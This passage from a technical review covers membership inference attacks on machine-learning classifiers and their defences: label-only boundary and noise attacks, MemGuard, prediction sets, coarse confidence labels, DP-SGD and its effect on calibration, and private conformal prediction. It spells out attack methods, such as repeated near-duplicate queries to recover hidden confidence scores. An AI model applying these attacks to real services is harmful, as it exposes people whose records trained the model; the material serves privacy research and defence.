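| Rounding to three decimals | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
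| Rounding to one decimal | 66% | 89% | 55% | 81% |
| Temperature of 5 | 66% | 88% | 55% | 79% |
| Temperature of 20 | 66% | 84% | 55% | 76% |
| Moderate L2 regularization | 72% | 77% | 56% | 66% |
| Strong L2 regularization | 63% | 53% | 35% | 52% |

Hiding 97 of the 100 classes made no difference to the attack, and rounding probabilities to one decimal place reduced its success by only two or three points. This rounding moves a probability by at most 5 percentage points, which is small if the probabilities for members and non-members differ by 20 or 30. The higher temperatures weakened the attack somewhat more, but an attacker who has the full list of probabilities can exactly reverse the temperature scaling.

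Removing the probability altogether had a much larger effect. Shokri and colleagues attribute the remaining leak to the model's mistakes, which differ between members and non-members. On the shopping data, the attack flagged 99% of members, and its precision of 60% implies that it also flagged about 66% of non-members. The model was right on 66% of new records, so the attack probably did little more than call every correctly classified record a member. This simpler method, the gap attack, could reach at most 67% accuracy on the shopping data and 72.5% on the hospital data.

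Attacks this weak are poor evidence that any one person was in the training data. If 1% of candidates were members, about 6% of the candidates the attack flagged as members on the shopping data would actually be members when the model returned the full list of probabilities, and 1.5% when it returned only the label. On these results, returning only the label looks like a reasonable defence. Moderate L2 regularization weakened the attack on the shopping data less, but it made the model more accurate and still gave users the probabilities.

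### Measuring confidence without seeing it

Shokri and colleagues' attack sent each record to the target once. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues also send altered copies of the record and note when the answer changes. Logistic regression shows why this works. For two outcomes, it calculates a score w·x + b from the record x, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and converts that score into a probability p. The answer changes where the score is zero and p is 50%. The shortest distance from the record to that boundary is

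distance = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖ = log(p / (1 − p)) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, which is the same for every record. The distance is therefore the model's confidence on the log-odds scale that LiRA uses, divided by a constant. If the hospital's model were a logistic regression and gave Anna 97% (about 3.5 on that scale), her blood values would have to change three and a half times as much to reverse the prediction as they would at 73% (1 on that scale). An attacker who can measure that distance has her confidence score, even if the hospital never releases it.

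Deep networks are not linear, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected the relationship to hold roughly, because such networks behave almost linearly close to real data. They tried three ways to estimate how firmly a network holds to its answer:

- The boundary attack starts from a random input that the network classifies differently. It moves that input closer and closer to the target record while making sure the answer stays different, and then measures the remaining distance.
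- The noise attack adds random noise to the record many times, or flips some of its yes-or-no features, and counts how often the network still gives the correct label.
- The augmentation attack rotates an image or shifts it by a pixel or two and records which versions the network classifies correctly.

In each case, the attacker uses a shadow model to decide which results indicate a member.

On CIFAR-100, an attack on the full list of probabilities was right 88.1% of the time, and the boundary attack was right 88.0% of the time. Combining the boundary attack with shifted images raised this to 89.2%. The attack on probabilities made only one query per image, so the higher figure does not show that labels contain more information than probabilities. An attacker who collected the probabilities for all the altered copies could do at least as well, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues did not test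 this.

They also trained models on the shopping and hospital records in the same way as Shokri and colleagues. With 10,000 queries per record, the noise attack was right 87.4% of the time on the shopping records and 80.3% on the hospital records. Shokri and colleagues had reached 66% and 73% with a single label per record, so most of the protection they had measured came from the attacker querying each record only once.

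On CIFAR-10, the boundary attack needed about 2,500 queries per image, which cost about $0.25 on one commercial service, to match the attack that uses probabilities. Even with fewer than 100 queries, the label-only attacks beat the gap attack by four points. Choquette-Choo and colleagues doubt that limiting queries would help, because an attacker can spread them over many accounts.

Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, also found that members lie further from the decision boundary than non-members. Their label-only attacks sometimes outperformed earlier score-based attacks, and kept working reasonably well unless the developer regularized the model heavily.

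These accuracies are still little help in judging whether an attacker could credibly claim that a particular person was a member. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested equal numbers of members and non-members, and their attacks found nearly all the members. An accuracy of 87.4% therefore means that the attack also flagged about a quarter of the non-members. If 1% of candidates were members, only about 4% of those it flagged would be members. Aerni and colleagues' label-only attack on mislabelled images provides stronger evidence about individuals.

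Label-only attacks can also find a leak that the scores do not reveal. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on 2,500 images and shifted copies of them. With shifts of up to five pixels, accuracy on new images rose from 49.7% to 58.7%, and the attack on probabilities became weaker. The attack that uses shifted images became stronger, and it outperformed even the earlier attack on probabilities against networks trained without the copies. The network had learned to classify the shifted copies too, so the labels it gave them revealed which originals were in the training set.

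In a comparison by He and colleagues, augmentation was the best of six defences, even against an attacker who allowed for it. They therefore disagree that it makes things worse overall. The results may differ partly because Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained on every possible shift of every image to measure the worst case, whereas developers usually pick shifts at random.

### Adding noise to the scores

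MemGuard, which Jia and colleagues published in 2019, alters the probabilities just before the service returns them. For each query, it looks for a limited change that would mislead a membership attack without changing the most likely class. It then applies that change with a certain probability.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this approach "confidence masking". They tested a version of MemGuard with no limit on how much it could change the probabilities. The table shows how often each attack was right. The gap attack and the noise attack use only labels, so their results are the same with and without MemGuard.

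| Dataset | Gap attack | Noise attack | Attack on probabilities, no defence | Attack on probabilities, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | 73.9% | 80.3% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 87.4% | 86.1% | 50.0% |
| Location check-ins | 72.1% | 89.2% | 92.6% | 50.0% |
| Census records | 58.7% | 58.7% | 59.9% | 50.0% |

MemGuard's altered probabilities still reveal the most likely class, so anyone who has them can run the gap attack and be right 73.9% of the time on the hospital records. The attack on probabilities was right only 50% of the time because the attacker had tuned it on shadow models without MemGuard, so it relied on high confidence that the noise had removed. An auditor who ran only that attack and got 50% should be suspicious of the result rather than conclude that MemGuard worked perfectly.

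Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend using the gap attack as a check. If an attack on the scores does much worse than the gap attack, the defence is probably only hiding the leak. HAMP's output replacement has the same limitation, because it also keeps the top answer.

When He et al. gave the attacker shadow models defended by MemGuard, as the target was, the defence reduced the accuracy of the best attack on CIFAR-100 only from 97.6% to 93.9%. Their label-only attack, which saw only predicted labels, was 94.0% accurate without any defence, so MemGuard's noise had removed little more than the advantage of seeing scores. These networks were heavily overfitted, which makes every attack look strong.

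A defence applied during training can also give false reassurance. Adversarial regularization trains a classifier alongside a simulated attacker and penalises the classifier whenever its scores help the attacker. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tuned this defence until the attack that used probabilities was within three points of random guessing. The label-only attacks still did significantly better, because the network remained much more accurate on its training images than on new ones.

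They conclude that a defence has to narrow this accuracy gap. Of the methods they tried, only strong L2 regularization and differentially private training consistently reduced the leak, and both made the networks less accurate. Transfer learning helped with a smaller loss of accuracy. When they retrained only the last layer of a network already trained on other images, the label-only attacks did no better than the gap attack.

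### Returning a set of possible answers

A prediction set shows users how uncertain a model is without giving a probability. A confident model might return only "pneumonia", and an unsure one "pneumonia, bronchitis or asthma". Cresswell describes conformal prediction, a common way to build such sets. The developer calculates how badly the correct label fits the model's output for each record held out from training, then chooses a cut-off that about 90% of the correct labels pass. For a new patient, the model returns every label that passes. If new patients resemble the held-out ones, the set contains the right label at least 90% of the time on average.

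This guarantee limits one simple attack, which calls a patient a member whenever the set contains the right label. Like the gap attack, it depends on a difference between two rates:

attack accuracy = ½ + ½ · (share of members' sets with the right label − share of non-members' sets with the right label)

The first share can be at most 100% and the second is at least 90%, so the attack is right at most 55% of the time. But an attacker can also use the number of labels in the set, because a model that is more confident about its training records will return shorter sets for them.

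Zhu and colleagues' theory of the attacker's advantage considers an attacker who receives either the full list of probabilities, the probability of the correct label, or the set of all labels whose probability reaches a threshold q. In their simulations, the full list helped the attacker most and the set helped least.

The full list must come first, because anyone who has it can work out the other two. According to Zhu and colleagues' formulas, the gap between the full list and the correct label's probability grows with the number of classes. In their standard case, with ten classes, the upper limit on the attacker's advantage is 75 points for the full list and 46 for the correct label's probability. Shokri and colleagues' results suggest the difference may be smaller in practice. With 100 classes, their attacker did only one to three points worse with the top score than with the full list.

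How much a set leaks depends on its threshold. In the standard case, an attacker who sees the exact probability of the correct label can gain an advantage of 18 points. With a threshold of 20%, the set contains the correct label 90% of the time for records the model was not trained on and 96% of the time for records it was. Checking whether the set contains the correct label therefore gives the attacker an advantage of 6 points, although the other labels in the set may add to it.

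With a threshold of 60%, the two figures are 35% and 53%, and the advantage is almost 18 points again. That threshold is close to 56%, the best cut-off for an attacker who sees the exact probability, so the set reveals nearly as much as the probability would. Such sets would hardly help a hospital, because they would omit the correct label for most new patients and often be empty. In this example, a threshold that makes the sets useful also makes them leak less.

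### Why a random set has a guarantee and a fixed one does not

Zhu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the advantage from a set:

advantage from the set ≤ δ × (upper limit for the full list)

The square of δ is the largest total variation distance between the sets that any two lists of probabilities produce. The distance for two lists is 0 if they produce the same sets equally often and 1 if they never produce the same set.

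With a fixed threshold, a given list always produces the same set. One list might always give "pneumonia" and another always "asthma", so the distance between them is 1 and δ is also 1. The upper limit for the set is then no lower than for the full list. The proof therefore cannot guarantee that the set leaks less than the list, although it did leak less in the simulations.

Zhu and colleagues therefore also considered sets with an element of chance. A label with probability pₖ enters the set with probability

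1 / (1 + exp(−(pₖ − q) / T))

where a larger T makes the choice more random. Any list can now produce any set, so the distance is always below 1 and the limit is lower than for the full list. With two classes and a threshold of 50%, the formulas give:

| T | Chance that the set includes a label with 100% probability | Chance that it includes a label with 0% probability | Limit compared with the full list |
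|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no randomness) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 0.25 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 87.3% |
| 1 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 49.5% |

A strong guarantee makes the sets much less useful. To halve the limit, the hospital would have to leave a diagnosis out of the set 38% of the time when the model is certain of it. Adding only a little randomness keeps the sets useful but hardly lowers the limit.

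The theory also assumes that the attacker queries the model once. If the service made a new random choice each time, an attacker could repeat the query, count how often each label appeared and estimate the probabilities. The service could prevent this by always returning the same set for the same record, but the attacker could then send slightly different versions of the record.

Cresswell writes that Zhu and others developed attacks on prediction sets and showed empirically that the sets raise an attacker's success rate. If he means the paper discussed here, the evidence is weaker than he suggests, because its results on sets come from simulations, not from attacks on a real classifier. A direct test would be to build conformal sets for models trained with and without each record, and then run LiRA on the contents and size of the sets.

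### What users lose

Suppose a hospital's well-calibrated model makes predictions for 100 patients. It is 95% sure about half of the predictions and 55% sure about the others. About 25 of the predictions will be wrong, and 22 or 23 of those errors will be in the less certain half. Doctors who see the confidence scores can order another test for those 50 patients. Without the scores, they would have to retest everyone or accept errors they can't locate.

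In its guidance on AI security, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advises that where attackers can exploit confidence information, withholding it could reduce the risk. But it adds that developers need to balance this against users' need to know whether to rely on an output, and that the right balance depends on the use. In a separate audit checklist, *Information security and integrity*, the ICO asks organisations that process biometric data, such as facial images, to consider whether users need confidence information at all.

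The advice is still in place but may change. According to the introduction to the ICO's *Guidance on AI and data protection*, the regulator last updated the guidance in March 2023 and has had it under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that, in October 2026, the regulator still listed it among the existing guidance that its work on AI agents builds on. The regulator is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which it will take into account when enforcing the law. In a response to the government in May, the ICO (2026) named its AI code of practice a priority for 2026/27.

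The ICO gives face recognition as an example of a system that should perhaps withhold confidence scores, since an attacker can use them to reconstruct a face. Withholding the scores makes reconstruction harder but does not prevent it. In tests by Struppek and colleagues on ordinary networks, an attack that used only the answers succeeded almost as often as one that used the confidence scores.

The ICO also recommends monitoring queries and limiting how many each user can make. These measures become more useful when a service withholds its scores. LiRA can test Anna's record with one query to the hospital's model, which would look like any other request. A boundary attack might need thousands of queries about nearly identical blood values, which the hospital could notice, particularly if every user needed a verified account.

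Developers of language models have to decide whether to return token probabilities. GPT-4.1-mini's interface can return them, while other services withhold them. Yi and Li's attack still worked without them, but the attacker had to sample the model's text many times. Honest users who want to check how sure the model is would have to do the same. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't withhold token probabilities.

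### "High confidence" or 97%?

A service could also replace the number with a word. In the example with 100 patients, "high" and "low" would be as useful to the doctors as 95% and 55%, because the doctors would retest the same 50 people either way. The developer could still calibrate the words by publishing how often "high" predictions were right. But if "high" means anything above 90%, it hides the difference between predictions that are wrong one time in eleven and predictions that are wrong one time in a hundred.

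Anna's two curves from the LiRA example, centred on 73% without her record and 95% with it, show what a word in place of a number would reveal about her. The table compares an attacker who sees the exact probability with attackers who see something coarser. Its last column gives the share of models trained on her record that the attacker could identify while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the models trained without it.

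| What the hospital returns | Largest possible advantage | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 68 points | 14% |
| Probability to the nearest 1% | 68 points | 13% |
| Probability to the nearest 10% | 67 points | 2% |
| "High" above 90%, otherwise "not high" | 67 points | 0.7% |
| "High" above 99%, otherwise "not high" | 5.5 points | 5.6% |

Coarse scores barely reduce the attacker's largest advantage, which fits the small effect of rounding in Shokri and colleagues' experiments. But coarsening makes it much harder to conclude with confidence that anyone's record was in the training data. If "high" starts at 90%, about 12% of the models trained without Anna's record also return "high" for her. To limit false positives to one in a thousand, the attacker could act on only about one "high" in 116, chosen at random.

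The cut-off matters as much as the number of words. If the hospital reserved "high" for probabilities above 99%, the word would rarely appear, but a model trained on Anna's record would be about 340 times as likely to output it as one trained without it. To protect patients, a hospital should therefore avoid a separate category for near-certain predictions, although those may be the ones doctors most want to identify.

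These figures assume that the attacker asks about Anna's record only once. An attacker who repeats the query, changing her blood values a little each time, could find the point where "high" becomes "not high". In a logistic regression, the attacker can calculate the exact probability from the distance to that point, or from the distance to a change of diagnosis. Each additional word for confidence creates another such point, so coarse wording works best when the service also limits repeated queries about similar records.

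## Differential privacy and its effect on calibration

A hospital could release exact probabilities for any number of queries if no single patient's record could change them much. Differential privacy ensures this by limiting each record's influence during training. Hiding or blurring the score cannot ensure it, because the trained model stays unchanged. The limit on each record's influence holds whether or not the model's confidence is accurate, but the usual way of achieving it tends to make classifiers overconfident.

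### What the guarantee allows an attacker

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the records, so the same data can produce many different models. Take two datasets, X and X′, that are identical except that only one of them contains Anna's record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P(M(X) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(X′) ∈ S) + δ

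The privacy budget ε sets the largest factor by which one record can raise or lower the probability of any outcome. The much smaller δ allows for rare outcomes that break this limit. Developers usually set δ no higher than one divided by the number of records.

To see what this means for an attack, let S be all the models for which the attacker would call Anna a member. The probability of S is the true-positive rate (TPR) if her record was in the training data and the false-positive rate (FPR) if it was not, so

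TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Applying the definition to the remaining models, for which the attacker would call her a non-member, gives a second limit:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR)

The lower of the two applies. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, the results are:

| ε | Largest change in any probability | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
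| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20 times | 20% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |
| 16 | 8.9 million times | 99.99999% |

Guessing would find 1% of members, and an attack on a model with ε = 1 can do only slightly better. With ε = 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. In the earlier example of the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), a confidence of 97% was about 20 times as likely if Anna's record was in the training data. If the hospital had trained with ε = 1, that factor could not have exceeded 2.7, apart from the rare cases covered by δ.

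The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If Anna has five notes and the developer protects each note separately with ε = 1, the budget for all five together is 5. The limit on the true-positive rate then rises from 2.7% to 99.3%. Some developers therefore protect all of a person's data as one unit, which requires more noise.

### Clipping and noise

Most developers of private neural networks use an algorithm called DP-SGD. According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), both Google and Meta have used it, and Meta publishes an open-source version in its Opacus library.

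Ordinary training calculates a gradient for each record, which is the direction and size of the weight change that would reduce the loss on that record fastest. It then averages the gradients over a small batch and adjusts the weights. DP-SGD adds two steps:

1. It clips each gradient g to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C / ‖g‖).
2. It adds random noise from a bell curve to the sum of the clipped gradients. The noise has a standard deviation of σC for each weight, where σ is a constant that the developer chooses.

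For a batch of B records and a learning rate η, the update is

new weights = old weights − (η / B) · (Σ clipped gradients + noise)

If the clipping threshold C is 1 and Anna's gradient has a length of 5, DP-SGD shortens it to 1. Her record can then change the sum of the gradients by at most 1, whatever it contains, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. Every step uses up some of the privacy budget, so the developer has to account for the total number of steps when choosing the noise level σ.

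### What the hospital may then release

Anything calculated from a differentially private model, without using the training data again, keeps the guarantee. Any set of answers corresponds to the set of models that would produce them, and the inequality already covers that set. The hospital can therefore release the full list of probabilities, or even the model's weights. The same limit applies to LiRA and to a label-only attack with thousands of queries.

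The hospital can also adjust the model's confidence after training, using a temperature chosen without looking at patient data. If it instead fits the temperature to other patients' records, the result depends on those records, which private training of the original model does not protect. The same problem arises with the held-out records a developer uses to build prediction sets. The hospital needs a second private procedure to protect these patients. How much this matters in practice depends on how badly private training damages calibration.

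### Why private classifiers become overconfident

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, found that differentially private training made calibration worse. We might have expected it to improve calibration, because differential privacy prevents a model from fitting individual records too closely. They fine-tuned public pre-trained networks with ε = 8 on three image tasks and four text tasks. The last column of the table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) after a private form of temperature scaling.

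| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, private | ECE, ordinary | ECE, private | ECE, private and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0% | 79.5% | 7.9% | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 70.4% | 68.4% | 10.6% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 82.5% | 75.8% | 3.5% | 15.4% | 5.4% |
| MNLI (logical relation of two sentences) | 86.4% | 82.8% | 7.0% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 91.4% | 85.0% | 2.8% | 14.9% | 9.2% |
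| QQP (duplicate questions) | 90.4% | 86.9% | 8.9% | 13.0% | 6.4% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 93.2% | 89.2% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 6.7% |

Private training raised the average ECE from 6.4% to 13.2%. The private models gave nearly every example a confidence close to 100%. Their lower accuracy does not explain the worse calibration. Zhang and colleagues stopped ordinary training early to bring that model's accuracy within one point of the private model's, and it was still much better calibrated.

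They identify clipping as a major cause, and a small calculation shows how it can lead to overconfidence. Suppose ten patients have identical blood values and nine of them respond to treatment. In logistic regression, with the blood values scaled to length 1, the length of a patient's gradient is the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. At a prediction of 90%, the nine responders' gradients each push the probability up with a strength of 0.1, and the other patient's pushes it down with a strength of 0.9. The pushes cancel out, so training settles at 90%, which is calibrated.

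If the developer clips gradients at 0.1, the downward push that corrects a confident mistake shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1, but the upward pushes stay the same. The probability then rises until the nine upward pushes add up to 0.1, which happens at 98.9%.

Experiments support this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues raised the clipping limit and kept ε fixed, calibration improved and accuracy changed little. With noise but no clipping, ECE was low and accuracy was high. Developers can't leave clipping out, though, because without it one record could change the sum by any amount. *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Wang and Long, 2021) also concludes from mathematical analysis that clipping changes the course of training, and that noise has no effect on it in the limit of very small steps, although real training takes larger ones.

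Bu and colleagues proposed multiplying all gradients by the same factor, which would keep the balance at 90% in the example. But their method drops gradients above a second limit, so it could discard the non-responder. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the method lowered the ECE on Food101 from 15.4% to 10.2% but made almost no difference on the text tasks.

The damage to calibration can be small on an easy task. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) reports ECEs between 2.3% and 3.4% for DP-SGD on handwritten digits, and between 2.0% and 3.0% for its own variant.

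Private models are also overconfident in a different way from ordinary ones. Carrell and colleagues found that ordinary networks are usually well calibrated on their training records but not on new ones. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on QNLI, the private model's ECE was high on both groups, with only a small gap between them, so ECE alone would do little to help an attacker tell members from non-members.

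### Repairing confidence without a new leak

To repair calibration, Zhang and colleagues trained the model with DP-SGD on 90% of the data, then used DP-SGD again to fit a temperature on the other 10%. If each stage satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, so does the whole procedure, because each person's record appears in only one stage. If both stages had used the same records, the simplest calculation would have doubled both ε and δ.

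This reduced the average ECE from 13.2% to 6.6%. Making the temperature private barely affected calibration, because a single number fitted to thousands of records depends very little on any one of them. On Food101, the ECE was 5.40% with a private temperature and 5.39% with an ordinary one. Setting aside a tenth of the data lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

The repaired models were about as well calibrated as the ordinary models in the table, which Zhang and colleagues had not rescaled. The comparison shows that a developer can improve calibration substantially without weakening the formal guarantee, which contradicts the general claim that better calibration must expose the training data. It doesn't show that private training no longer harms calibration, because an ordinary model would probably improve with temperature scaling too.

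Rescaling works less well on unfamiliar data. Zhang and colleagues tested the MNLI model on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose superficial reasoning. The private model was right 52% of the time and had an ECE of 48%, which rescaling reduced only to 35%. A hospital that fitted a temperature to its own patients could not assume that the same temperature would work for another hospital's patients.

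Several hospitals could fit the temperature together without sharing records. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-Hoc Calibration* (Maddock, Cormode and Maple, 2025) studies this for federated learning. Each participant fits a temperature to its own data and sends only that number. A server then averages the numbers and adds noise. The privacy guarantee covers everything a participant contributes, not just one record.

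They measured a separate calibration error for each class and averaged the results, which gives much smaller figures than the ECE when there are many classes. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 1, the shared temperature lowered this error from 8.1% to 4.4%. Without privacy noise, the error fell to 2.4%. On handwritten digits and house numbers, where the error was already low, the private temperature made almost no difference.

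The noise degraded more flexible corrections more because they have more numbers to protect. One that used a small neural network increased the CIFAR-10 error to 10.0% and also reduced accuracy. Maddock and colleagues trained the original classifiers without differential privacy, so their results concern only the data used for recalibration, and the classifiers could still leak their own training records.

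### Private prediction sets

Protecting patients' privacy takes even more care with prediction sets than with a temperature. If the hospital scores each held-out patient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis, the cut-off for sets that include that diagnosis 90% of the time is a single patient's score. Someone who knew the other patients' scores might be able to tell whose it was.

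Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Private Prediction Sets*, choose the cut-off at random instead. They divide the range of scores into bins and select one of the bin edges, and the further an edge lies from the wanted rank, the less likely they are to select it. Because an unlucky choice could leave out too many correct labels, they also aim for a higher rank. For n patients, m bins and an error rate of α, such as 10%, that rank is

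(n + 1)(1 − α) / (n(1 − γα)) + (2 / (εn)) · log(m / (γα))

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that they choose to make the rank as low as possible. With ε = 1, one bin per patient and a coverage target of 90%, the formula gives 90.4% for 10,000 patients and 92.9% for 1,000. For 100 patients it exceeds 100%, so the cut-off has to be at least as high as every patient's score. The sets would then include almost every plausible diagnosis.

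On CIFAR-10, with 5,000 held-out images and ε = 8, choosing the cut-off privately barely enlarged the sets. Private training enlarged them more, because it reduced the model's accuracy from 73% to 67%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested a model that classifies chest X-rays as normal, viral pneumonia or bacterial pneumonia. With 1,000 held-out X-rays, the private sets had a median coverage of 90.4%. They trained that model without differential privacy, so the privacy guarantee did not cover the patients in its training data.

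Cresswell warns that private cut-offs lead to larger sets, which overstate the model's uncertainty. He adds that clipping enlarges them further by making the model miscalibrated. The effect of private cut-offs is small for a hospital with 10,000 held-out patients but could make the sets useless for one with 100.

Romanus and Molinari (2025), in *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search*, look for a cut-off with less padding. They start with the midpoint of the possible scores, count how many patients score below it, add noise to the count, and continue in the upper or lower half. After 34 rounds or so, the remaining range is tiny. They compared this with the earlier method on simulated data with two possible labels, using 2,400 records to set the cut-off:

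| Stated privacy budget | Coverage, Angelopoulos and colleagues | Average set size | Coverage, Romanus and Molinari | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 2.00 | 90.0% | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 94.0% | 1.57 | 90.0% | 1.40 |
| 1 | 92.2% | 1.48 | 90.0% | 1.40 |
| 3 | 90.8% | 1.43 | 90.0% | 1.40 |
| 10 | 90.2% | 1.41 | 90.0% | 1.40 |

With the strictest privacy budget, the older method returned both labels almost every time. But the comparison is unfair to it, because the two methods measure the budget differently. Romanus and Molinari set the noise using a different parameter, ρ, but treat ρ as if it were ε. Their conversion formula, with δ = 0.00001, turns a ρ of 0.1 into an ε of about 2.2 and a ρ of 1 into about 7.8. At an ε of 7.8, the older method's sets would contain about 1.41 labels instead of 1.40, so most of the apparent advantage disappears.

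The newer method also lacks the strict coverage guarantee. In a test with only 24 held-out records, its sets contained the right label 85% of the time instead of 90%. Private training again had a larger effect than the choice of cut-off. With the newer method, the average set contained 1.18 labels for an ordinary model and 1.40 for a private one.

Both methods need separate records for training and for setting the cut-off. *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses all the records for both. Normally this would make the cut-off too low, because a model is too confident about the records it was trained on. But a private model changes little when one record is added or removed, which makes membership inference harder and also means that the model's scores on training records should resemble its scores on new ones.

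To allow for the remaining difference, Wu and colleagues lower the permitted error rate from α to e^(−ε₁)(α − δ), where ε₁ is the privacy budget for training. For a 90% target, an ε₁ of 0.05 lowers the error rate from 10% to 9.5%, which would enlarge the prediction sets only slightly. An ε₁ of 2 lowers it to 1.4%, which would make the sets much larger. The method therefore suits strict budgets best. In experiments with a total budget of 0.1, mostly on predicting numbers rather than labels, it produced shorter prediction intervals than the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues. Its proof of coverage needs two additional assumptions about the scores, which may be difficult to check on real data.

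### Language models that know less

Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, with differential privacy throughout, at ε = 2. *VaultGemma* (2025), its technical report, called it the largest open-weight language model trained this way so far. Researchers were still using it as their main example in September 2026. It is small compared with the models discussed earlier, such as Llama 3.1 70B.

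Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked VaultGemma and several ordinary models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles. Another language model split each article into separate claims and checked them against the real article. The table shows the average share it judged correct:

| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science | Random articles |
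|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma did worse than Gemma 3 and Gemma 2 on every set. Neither is a perfect comparison, because Gemma 3 is the same size but was trained on different data, and Gemma 2 was trained on the same data mixture but is twice as large. On the science articles, VaultGemma was about as accurate as GPT-2 XL, which was released in 2019, before those articles were written.

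Fine-tuning a larger model privately did less harm but also taught it less. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On AI topics that were new to the model, the share of correct claims rose from 32.9% to 37.7% without differential privacy. It rose only to 33.8% with ε = 16 and fell to 31.6% with ε = 8.

A private model should not learn a fact that appears in only one record, but it can also fail to learn facts that are repeated often. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. With ε = 30, it learned only the facts that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes over the data (900 times in all), and with ε = 13 or less it learned none.

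In classifiers, clipping pushes confidence towards 100%, but the fine-tuned language models became less certain. They spread their probability over more possible next tokens, especially when ε was smaller. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that this moves probability towards false statements. They tested the idea by adding noise to the word-pair counts of a very simple language model, and it produced more false statements. But adding noise to counts differs from DP-SGD, and they did not measure the fine-tuned models' calibration error. A model that has learned less should be less certain, so a flatter distribution may still be well calibrated.

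If only Anna's note mentions her hives, a private model should not be able to reveal them. But when a doctor at the clinic asks about her reaction, the model may invent one instead of replying "I don't know". Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether further training could teach private models to refuse such questions.

### How much protection does a large ε give?

Many of the experiments with private classifiers used ε = 8. At that value, an attacker could find nearly every member at a false-positive rate of 1% without violating the guarantee. This is only an upper limit, and real attacks may do much worse. But Leino and Fredrikson found in *Stolen Memories* (2019) that their attack was nearly as accurate at ε = 16 as against a model with no protection. Small values of ε weakened the attack but often made the model significantly less accurate.

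Unusual records are the most exposed when the guarantee is loose. Aerni and colleagues' DP-SGD model leaked far fewer of the mislabelled training images than HAMP did, but it still leaked 2.7% of them, 27 times the rate from guessing. A small amount of noise can therefore be useful even when the formal limit on leakage is close to 100%, but a hospital would have to rely on tests with known attacks instead of a proof.

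A large ε can also make a model look less safe than it is. In *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy*, Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2024) recommend setting the noise level directly from the attack success a developer will accept. They argue that choosing ε first and converting it into a risk leads developers to add more noise than they need.

The difference can be large even in a simple case. Suppose the hospital trains its model in a single step, with noise whose standard deviation equals the largest change that Anna's gradient could cause. In the worst case, the attacker must distinguish two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best possible attack has a true-positive rate of 9.2%. With δ = 0.00001, the same noise corresponds to an ε of about 4.4, for which the general formula gives a limit of 80%.

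If the hospital wanted to keep the true-positive rate below 9.2% and relied only on the formula, it would choose an ε of about 2.2 and add 1.8 times as much noise. With the direct calculation, it can add less noise, which should make the model more accurate, and still keep Anna's risk within the hospital's limit. That limit applies even if the attacker has the model's weights.
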